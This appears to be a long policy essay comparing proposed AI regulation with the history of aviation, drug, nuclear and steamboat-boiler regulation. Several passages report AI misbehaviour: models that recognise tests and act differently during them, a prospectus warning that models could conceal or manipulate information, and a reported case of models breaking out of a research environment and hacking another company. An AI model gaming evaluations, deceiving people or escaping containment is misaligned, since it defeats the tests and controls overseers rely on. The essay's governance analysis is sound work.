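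Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She said that the safeguards need more research, which will take time, and that the practical work must begin now. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, says in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture." He explains that aviation learnt through accidents. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, points out in the same article that nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft, while there is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety in AI. More research may not produce that agreement.

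### Rules that harden around the wrong risks

Amodei's worry about the laws of 2024 applies to any early law, which may target the wrong risk and then be hard to change. Several governance schemes have already run into a similar problem. They use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to cover, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early attempts to regulate cyberspace as a case of rules that reached too far.

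Legislators can plan for revision from the start, for instance by setting a date for review. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible regulation as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, and Kolt and colleagues find some provision for change in each of the main AI frameworks they examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology promises regular reviews of its voluntary framework. The EU's AI Act is difficult to amend, but officials can update certain provisions and rely on technical standards and a code of practice outside the Act. However, a rule that officials can easily correct is also easy to revoke. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was easy to modify, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

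A narrow scope reduces the damage from a mistaken rule. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. But the narrower the list, the more likely it is to omit a danger that nobody foresaw. The process rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* can cover such dangers because they do not specify in advance which risks matter. A sensible statute would probably combine broad reporting duties with narrow powers to forbid.

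Duties can also become stricter as the evidence grows. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about the pace of AI can support the same law, because those who expect slow progress will expect these requirements not to take effect. It is difficult to know when a model has reached a milestone, because evaluations cannot show that it has not. The paper therefore recommends large safety margins, so some duties will apply before they are needed.

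Dennis Yap, the founder of a Singapore AI start-up, would instead scale duties by company size. He compares this to aviation, where a radio-controlled plane does not have to meet the rules for an A380. A regulator can check a company's size without evaluating its models, but a small company may still have a dangerous model.

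## The case that other industries are the wrong models

Amodei, Teo and Yap all reason from aviation, but a third group considers aircraft, medicines and reactors poor guides to what the rules for AI should be. Its members do not believe that governance must wait for the science, and some of them want strict rules. They disagree about the alternative. Faisal Hoque, who writes about management and technology, favours an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, would rely mainly on lawsuits.

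### Rules made for horses

Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, argues that officials borrow the wrong rules because people facing an unfamiliar problem tend to replace it with a familiar one that already has a remedy. Her example, in AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), is the nineteenth-century rule that a man with a red flag had to walk ahead of every motor car. Officials knew that runaway horses hurt people, so they held cars to walking pace. But a trained driver had more control over an engine than over a horse, so the rule guarded against a danger of the previous technology. It also delayed the benefits of faster travel, and pedestrians who relied on the flag did not learn to look out for themselves.

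Howell applied this to medicines when James Pethokoukis interviewed her for *Regulating AI* (2024). With a new drug, everyone knows that the people at risk are those who take it, and earlier testing gives scientists some idea of a safe dose. The maker has contracts with the firms that handle the drug, so it can control how the drug reaches patients. An AI developer may build on open-source software written by strangers and release a model that other strangers adapt. Nobody has a full list of the harms to test for. Howell suggests looking instead at how communities govern shared resources, which Elinor Ostrom studied.

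She would wait for more information and, in the meantime, rely on laws that apply after harm occurs. She supports this with a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with the number of uses. That evidence is weak because the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, and it predates agents that can break into computers. Her example also allows the conclusion that cars needed rules that suited them, since governments that dropped the flag requirement went on to license drivers and inspect vehicles.

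### One model, countless uses

A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, and a trial measures whether patients with that disease get better. Makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test this way, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, which examines the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter (2024) also argues that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier models badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define.

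*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper on policing, describes how building a predictive policing tool meant defining a task and measuring performance on it, which let researchers accumulate evidence about that task. A police force can now use a general-purpose model without doing either, and then that evidence doesn't accumulate.

Medicines are more like AI in this respect than they seem. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) points out that once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, American doctors may prescribe it for any other. When a trial found that dexamethasone, an approved drug, helped some COVID patients, doctors began prescribing it within hours. Regulators already accept, then, that approval covers only some of a product's uses. But a trained doctor decides on each new use of a drug, while anybody can find a new use for a chatbot.

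This difference weakens the case for approving AI models for a stated purpose. It matters much less for incident reporting or company inspections, which do not require a complete list of uses. Officials could also ask a narrower question before release, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, although current tests cannot reliably rule that out.

### Cheap copies

Hoque argues in Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* that drug regulation works because few companies can enter the market, the product is physical, and development is slow. He thinks AI lacks all three.

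He cites an average cost of $1.1 billion to bring a drug to market, which keeps the number of companies regulators must watch fairly small. A capable AI model costs a fraction of that, and people can adapt one on a home computer. This is a good objection to licensing every model, but a weak one to licensing frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. Part of a drug's cost pays for the trials that regulators require, so regulation itself creates some of the barrier to entry.

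Copying is a more serious difference, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts released weights, which spread cheaply, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Even a developer that keeps its weights private can lose some of its advantage through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for any single account.

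Copying makes it harder to recall an AI model or limit who may possess it. This strengthens the case for checks before release, which may be the last chance to stop the model from spreading. Hoque presents the lack of a recall as a reason not to regulate AI like drugs, but drug regulation relies mainly on a check before release.

He concedes that internal reviews and pre-release tests catch real errors, and that a company is better off with them than with nothing. He worries that they look for defects but leave managers falsely believing that misuse and rapid spread are covered too. For governments, he approves of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This is a strange choice for someone who objects that AI is not physical, because the IAEA's inspectors track nuclear material.

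### Years of review for months of use

Anthropic once shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks. Hoque infers from this that a drug-style process would always examine an obsolete model. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, contrasts the 10–15 years a typical drug takes with the 10–15 months many AI models last.

Those figures aren't comparable, because the years run from a drug's discovery to its registration and so include the research, while the months are roughly the life of a finished model. The relevant number is how long the official review would take. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has campaigned for testing before release, quotes the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight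 safety testing for AI*. If a model stays in use for a year, a 30-day wait is about 8% of its useful life, while a two-year review would take longer than that whole life.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a short review, also finds less to borrow from other industries. It warns that rapid change keeps altering what an audit before deployment must assess, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the endpoint of a clinical trial. It still treats clinical trials and aviation as useful examples of institutions.

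AI models are replaced too quickly for long trials of each one. But duties placed on the company, such as protecting whistleblowers or admitting inspectors, still apply when one model replaces another.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, whereas an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn’t Law*, add that inspectors could directly audit past technologies against regulations, but nobody can do this with a deep learning system. They still credit the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power with success, and would adapt that approach for AI.

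A reader's comment on Marcus's article cites Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. People at Volkswagen arranged that deception, so investigators could question employees and read the code. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The commenter thinks test designers will have to keep their methods secret and change them often, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are fair.

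Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that its models could "conceal or manipulate information", according to Reuters reporting quoted in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That possibility weakens every rule that treats a model's behaviour as evidence, including approval and, to a lesser extent, monitoring after release. Barriers such as cutting off a model's internet access don't depend on its honesty, but they can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

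### Queues, and a handicap against China

The title of Kahn's article refers to an objection that Sacks made in August 2026. Amodei and Hassabis had both backed a regulator that would test models before release, based on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would have to wait for their tests, which would slow American companies down horribly. He said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products and that "China's gonna win if we do this", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article favourable to him. He also expected regulatory capture, in which established companies turn the rules to their own advantage. In June he had put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according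 to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replies that many regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. Most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The United States won the Cold War while regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly.

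Restaurants are a fair counterexample to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but they don't address the concern about China, because restaurants in San Francisco don't compete with those in Beijing. Nuclear material is a better comparison, since the United States had a rival. However, the American government controlled the nuclear programme from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI and would bear the cost of a delay.

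A 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, which Sacks himself puts at six to nine months. Each later model would also arrive a month late, so the gap would shrink only once. A growing queue would be much worse, so the objection is strongest against an agency with too few staff or no deadline. Hassabis would eventually require every frontier model, including Chinese ones, to pass before deployment in the American market. Marcus agrees that China is catching up, but in *An open letter to David Sacks* he denies that too much American regulation is the reason.

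Foreign competition weakens the case for rules that hold back domestic companies for a long time, but it is a poor argument against incident reports, which don't cause delays.

Sacks would instead rely on product liability to discipline developers. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would override it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Courts developed product liability for physical goods, so it is itself a borrowed rule. The European Union is extending it to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Liability will be strict, meaning that a maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The Common Dreams article objects that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

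AI also differs from other regulated products in that it can create expressive content. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike, and considers the risk especially high for such a product. That is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, but they already have some without an approval agency. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A statute with published criteria and an appeal to a court could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

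### Opposite lessons from one industry

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and found that their authors often disagree about which lessons to draw from that history. Yet both sides tend to speak of "the nuclear model" or "the drug model" as if each industry offered only one lesson.

Secrecy in nuclear research is one example. Before the atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace judged that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success but probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not count on keeping a lead secret while they finish their safety research. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought secrecy could itself do harm by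 damaging deliberation and trust.

Researchers also disagree about the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One group treats its failure as a warning against any plan that locks in one country's advantage, while another wants to revive the idea behind it for AI. Researchers disagree about the IAEA and verification too. Many doubt that inspectors could verify limits on software, but Mauricio Baker thinks the problem may be manageable if inspectors track chips.

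Hatz finds that authors who write about domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic. They recommend that developers show their risks are below a set threshold, that one outside body have a clear mandate to oversee developers, and that companies decide in advance which events they must report. Most would adapt the nuclear rules. One proposal, for instance, lets private auditors check a company's governance and security but reserves the tests most critical to safety for a public body. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) similarly combine liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

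Optimism about these proposals is plausible, because a government can compel a company on its own territory to open its records and cannot do that to a rival state. But nobody has tried the proposals on frontier models. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some people who think the comparison is useless.

### A test for borrowed rules

It is better to examine one rule at a time than to argue over whole industries. For each rule, regulators can identify the feature of its home industry that makes it work and ask whether AI has that feature. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends a similar approach to existing laws, using biological weapons as an example. AI may make it quicker to learn how to develop a pathogen, but the physical obstacles probably remain, so controls that rely on them still work.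 A rule that relies on keeping methods out of published papers is more vulnerable, because a model might supply the missing knowledge.

Controls on uranium work because the material is scarce, physical and detectable. Advanced chips are also physical, and few companies make them, so the same approach partly applies. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does nothing about model weights that are already public.

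Banks have to check who their customers are, and this works because customers need a bank. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares finance, medicines and aviation as models for governing AI after training, calls such checks the closest structural fit. They could work where people reach a model through a company's servers, but would fail where people run their own copy.

A legislature could create some of the features that other industries have and AI lacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to cut corners on safety because they face regulatory approval, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. It adds that AI developers face little of this. Laws create approval requirements and liability, so their absence from AI is hardly an argument against introducing them. But a legislature cannot make a copied model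 recallable or supply a causal theory of how models behave.

The comparison with other industries also has to specify a date. Drug and aviation regulators have reliable tests today, but if they started work without them, the lack of such tests in AI is a weaker objection to starting now.

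## Whether other industries waited for the science

DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, claim that older industries waited for the science. They write that "the science always occurs first", and that policy that tries to predict science can cause confusion or worse. Their example is the early railway. Some people feared that a train's speed could disturb the minds of passengers and onlookers, and there was talk of requiring six-foot walls around the tracks. Policy could follow once people understood the technology, as with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which regulated American railways.

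These examples do not fully support the claim. The walls appear in the paper only as a proposal, and the 1887 Act dealt mainly with railway rates, which could be regulated without a scientific understanding of accidents.

The claim that other industries waited for the science may mean only that people have to notice a harm before they regulate it, which is nearly always true. The case for solving technical problems first depends on a stronger claim, that scientists must explain the harm before a rule can reduce it. Steamboat boilers, the subject of the first federal safety law in the United States, provide a test of this stronger claim because economists have reconstructed how often they exploded.

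### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites one historian's estimate that boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Crews knew that explosions tended to follow when a boiler's water ran low, but they could not explain why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded.

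The episode in the steamboat record that most supports waiting came in 1824, when the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour. The resolution died when there was "virtually no information available" about engines and boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban might well have targeted the wrong boats. Langlois and colleagues note that low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to 1832, although this is a count of injuries, not a rate.

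After a boiler explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, money for research on boilers. Historians consider this the first federal grant for science. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved the hydrogen theory. It also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure, and that pumping water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many people had believed the opposite.

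The Franklin Institute published its first report in 1836, two years before Congress passed a law, which fits the order of events DeFranco and Biersmith describe. But the study had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it. Voulgaris writes in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that members of Congress still argued in 1838 that they had too little evidence to say whether machinery or careless crews were to blame. They passed the law that July because three disasters since April had killed more than 300 people.

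Missing science was not the main reason Congress took so long to regulate steamboat boilers. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, treats doubts about Congress's power to interfere with private property and regulate commerce as a more serious obstacle than disagreement about why boilers exploded.

The 1838 Act required boiler inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the work, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

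In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new study of boiler explosions, with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, and printed 10,000 copies. Three years later Congress passed a much stricter law. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and an adequate water supply for the boilers. Passenger steamboats that did not comply could not get operating papers.

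Langlois and colleagues compiled explosion and death rates for each year on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The yearly rates average out as follows:

| Years | Federal law | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until July 1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
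| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

In the table, the death rate fell by about 69% from each period to the next, but that doesn't show the two Acts were equally effective. Explosions had been getting rarer since the 1820s, as boilermakers and engineers made many small improvements. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act, but they did find one for the 1852 Act. In their regression on the logarithm of the explosion rate, the coefficient for the years after the 1852 Act is −1.049. Since *e*^−1.049 is about 0.35, explosions were roughly 65% rarer than expected from the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding.

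That estimate comes from only eight years of data after the law. Several improvements also spread shortly before it, including a pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. To check the timing, the economists tested other years as the date of the change. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and significant but weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for 1852. The law probably caused much of the drop, though the pump may have contributed. Safety would also have kept improving without the law. The economists project that the rate without it would have been 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 0.22, but would have fallen to 0.37 by 1860.

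Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have mattered more than its rules, and people who want science first can cite this. But they also single out the water-pressure test as the most useful part of the 1852 Act, and an inspector could carry it out without knowing why boilers exploded. He did have to assume that a boiler that held at a high pressure would hold at a lower one. Crash tests allow this kind of inference, but tests of language models do not. The water-pressure test could not show what would happen when the water ran low and the iron overheated, so Congress needed a separate rule on water supply.

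Scientific advice did not always lead to good equipment. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats a safety device that the Treasury introduced on the western rivers as a failure of scientific technology.

People at the time disagreed about the new law. A supporter who had helped get it passed claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months. Another item in the magazine, *Steamboat Accidents*, reported a great number of accidents since the law took effect. Both can be right, since the supporter was writing only about passenger deaths on one river system.

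The worst disaster came later, and better science would not have prevented it. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, though its legal limit was 376. By some estimates, 1,800 died. The man who had patched its boiler testified that it needed more work and that the captain was in too much of a hurry. Nine supervising inspectors each ran a district in their own way, with nobody in charge of them, until Congress set up a central office in 1871.

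### Food and drugs

American food and drug law began with labels. From 1902, Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, fed volunteers preservatives such as formaldehyde to study the effects. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how Wiley's campaign led to the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and her essay is advocacy, but the main events are not in dispute.

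The 1906 Act required truthful labels on food and drugs, which chemists could check with the science they had. In 1916 they found that Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment was mostly mineral oil, and the government fined Stanley $20 without having to establish whether snake oil cured anything. The Act was correspondingly weak. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1911 that it covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not about its power to cure.

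In 1937 a badly prepared liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Basic tests available at the time would have revealed the danger, but US law did not require drugs to be tested for safety. A year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before they went on sale.

That power mattered most for a hazard the reviewer did not foresee. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness. Dozens of countries had it by 1960, when an application reached Frances Kelsey in her first month at the FDA. She knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the company had not supplied adequate evidence of the drug's safety. She refused to approve it despite heavy pressure from the company and criticism from colleagues. Reports of severe birth defects arrived from Europe in 1961. The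 drug deformed at least 10,000 children worldwide, and Kelsey's refusal spared the United States most of that harm.

Because the company had to prove its drug was safe, Kelsey only had to judge that it had not done so. She did not have to predict the birth defects. This is the best evidence in the history of drug regulation for governing before the science is settled, but it is a single case, and the rule depended on a reviewer who could recognise a poor study and would not give in to pressure.

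The scandal led to amendments in 1962, which required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works, to report its adverse effects, and to obtain informed consent from people in trials. Requiring proof that a drug works would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it did help people sleep. Congress used the disaster to fix a different problem. Lawmakers do this often, so the date of a reform is a poor guide to what they had just learnt.

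Javorsky also reports a possible downside of these laws. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold, halving roughly every nine and a half years. She blames this partly on regulators' growing caution, but also says that companies find the easiest drugs first. The decline alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

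### How regulators helped to create the science

The 1962 amendments required drug companies to show in trials that a drug worked before they could sell it. Before then, a company that paid for a careful trial was at a disadvantage against rivals that did not, and it risked learning that its product was useless. Once every company needed a trial, the expense no longer put careful companies at a disadvantage. Companies then had to hire people who could design trials, and the FDA had to hire people who could criticise them.

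The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with compelling companies to do and document research, and with organising "an entire field of expertise". The agency also analyses companies' data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions, so a company cannot rely on being the only one to have studied its product.

The claim is right about the use of trials but needs qualifying on where the methods came from. British researchers published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948, well before American law required controlled studies. Doctors and statisticians developed the method, and the regulator later made it mandatory for companies. Drug trials and drug regulation then improved together, and neither had to be complete before the other could begin.

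The government had paid for the research on boilers with a grant. Public grants suit questions about a whole class of products, such as whether water turns into hydrogen in a hot boiler. When the question is about a particular product, a duty to test is more suitable because the maker has the best access to the product and may have good reason not to test it voluntarily.

A duty to test may not work as well for AI. AI Now Institute points out that doctors, insurers and patient groups provide a second line of defence when an approved drug turns out to be harmful, and that doctors must act in their patients' interests. AI has few equivalent safeguards, and the people an AI system affects are often not the ones who chose to use it. Drug regulators also had a valid testing method they could require by 1962 at the latest, and AI regulators still lack one.

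### Aviation

The American aviation industry, unusually, asked for regulation. For more than two decades after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, no federal safety law covered aircraft or pilots. Manufacturers and would-be airlines came to believe that flying could not become a real business until the public trusted it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the Department of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. Engineers could not yet predict well how metal airframes would weaken over years of flying, but examiners did not need that knowledge to test a pilot's skill or eyesight.

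Flying became far safer in the decades after the 1926 Act, but engines, instruments and navigation also improved, so the decline in accidents does not prove what the Act itself achieved. Likewise, the decline in steamboat explosions after 1838 did not prove that the first steamboat law had worked.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not keep traffic apart in that airspace, so each crew had to see and avoid the other. Preventing such collisions required no new science. Radar had been in use since before the Second World War, but the government had not built enough of a system around it. After the collision it spent heavily on radar and controllers, and in 1958 Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, to manage the airspace.

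City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, counts this as a delay of 50 years between invention and regulation. That count leaves out the 1926 Act, which came 23 years after the invention. The magazine uses such delays to suggest that AI still has a little time before Congress creates a regulator, and it recommends that the industry regulate itself in the meantime. But the delays don't show that governments were right to wait, and some led to many deaths.

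### Known hazards and slow laws

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers more recent cases. Governor Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give three examples of rules that protected people while the industry prospered:

- **Pesticides:** regulators require studies of a product's toxicity and review it again as knowledge improves. They can also grant conditional approvals and emergency exemptions, so that a missing answer does not always stop a farmer from treating a crop.
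- **Building codes:** the rules are very specific, down to a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches in California. People arrived at them through "significant trial and error", and builders still put up houses every day.
- **Seat belts:** Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. Federal safety officials estimate that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades.

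Building codes are the clearest example here of rules that grew out of experience. City officials can learn that uneven steps cause falls without a theory of how people climb stairs. But they learn it from many small accidents in many buildings, and they can correct the code before the next building goes up.

The law on seat belts came nine years after the device, over the car industry's opposition. In 1984, a poll found that 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Tobacco regulation took longer. Researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first federal requirement, a mild warning on the packet, came in 1966. Good science may be necessary for some rules, but these cases show that a government can have it for years and do little.

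Delay also made the internet harder to secure. Researchers had described serious weaknesses in computer security by 1976. In 1988 a student released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By then the early designs were hard to replace, and the weaknesses remained when the network opened to business.

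Bommasani and colleagues chose the pesticide, building and seat belt cases as examples of success, and they estimate lives saved only for seat belts. They say AI differs from these cases because a government can enforce a building code within its borders more easily than a rule on software. They add that a passenger who fastens a seat belt is safer whatever other people do, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. They also think AI moves too fast for the decades of debate that seat belts had.

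### Britain's red flag

Howell's story of the man with the red flag is the usual counterexample to early regulation, though the details change the story somewhat. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required each to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with the flag. Parliament had in mind steam traction engines, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons and had already caused fatal accidents. Horse-carriage and railway businesses, which stood to lose from the competition, also lobbied for strict limits.

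The rule was crude but not absurd for a 14-ton engine on a road full of horses. It became absurd when the same limits applied to light motor cars. Parliament did not lift the walking-pace limits until 1896, when it allowed 14 miles an hour. The law may have lost Britain its early lead in road vehicles, as many people have since argued, but Karl Benz patented his motor car only in 1886, so the law can have held back cars like his for only about ten years. In the twenty years before that, it affected steam vehicles, whose prospects on the road were less certain.

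The British case is therefore good evidence against rules that nobody revises, especially when established competitors help write them. It is weaker evidence against making any rule in 1865, because anyone who waited to fully understand motor cars would have made no rules for traction engines for twenty years.

### What survives in the record

These cases show that a rule can reduce a harm before scientists can explain it. Kelsey blocked thalidomide without knowing what it did to a fetus, and inspectors in the 1850s could find weak boilers without a theory of explosions. Nuclear regulators licensed reactors before anyone could calculate the risk of a serious accident. But most of the rules that worked depended on more limited knowledge, such as how to analyse a liniment or how to tell a strong boiler from a weak one. The inspections required by the 1838 Act achieved little because inspectors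 had no test for boiler strength and had the wrong incentives.

This history is also a biased sample. Suppose governments had made early rules for ten new technologies, and the rules worked and lasted in three cases but failed and disappeared in seven. A historian who began with today's regulatory agencies would find the three and conclude that early rules usually succeed. Aviation, medicines and building are all large industries that have been regulated for generations. A technology that early rules had stopped from developing would leave no industry to study, and few people would write its history. The red flag law is famous partly because cars succeeded despite it.

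The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Newspapers covered the Sultana explosion and the Grand Canyon collision, but few people write about a boiler that an inspector condemned before it burst. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is an exception only because birth defects in Europe, where the drug was sold, showed what she had prevented.

The most serious limit on the analogy with AI is that some AI disasters could be too large to learn from. Congress acted on boilers after a series of explosions, on drug safety after the sulfanilamide deaths, and on air traffic after the collision of 1956. Each disaster, though terrible for its victims, was small enough for the country to learn from. There were hundreds of separate boiler failures, so economists could later work out which law had helped. Governments may be able to learn the same way from the everyday harms of AI, where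 failures are frequent and limited. But a government that waited for similar evidence about an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable system could be waiting for a disaster that leaves it no chance to revise the rule.

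## Approval before release and what tests can prove

Governments usually turn to approval regulation when a disaster would be too harmful to learn from by trial and error, because it lets an official refuse a product before the public uses it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a firm must test its product before taking the next step, such as releasing it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Requiring tests without giving the regulator a veto is a weaker measure. For example, President Biden's executive order required some developers to report test results, but approval did not depend on them. Some rules restrict entry to a market without requiring any tests, as when a city limits the number of taxis.

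### A drug's path through the FDA

A company that has tested a new drug on animals needs permission before it tries the drug on people. It files an application with its toxicity data, manufacturing details and study plans, and the FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can stop the study if volunteers would face unreasonable risks, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application has too little information about the dangers. It rarely does so, and more often sends comments that improve the study. The application also gives the agency a record of the drug and who is testing it.

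Trials on people have three phases. These are the typical figures in the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
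| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the percentages shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Most of the others drop out before any official has to refuse them.

The company then submits a dossier with reports on all its studies, data and analyses. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have 6 to 10 months. Doctors and statisticians examine the trial results, pharmacologists examine the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. A senior official decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA may also ask for more studies, and a company that disagrees can appeal. If the FDA approves the drug, it and the company agree on the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and how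 to use it.

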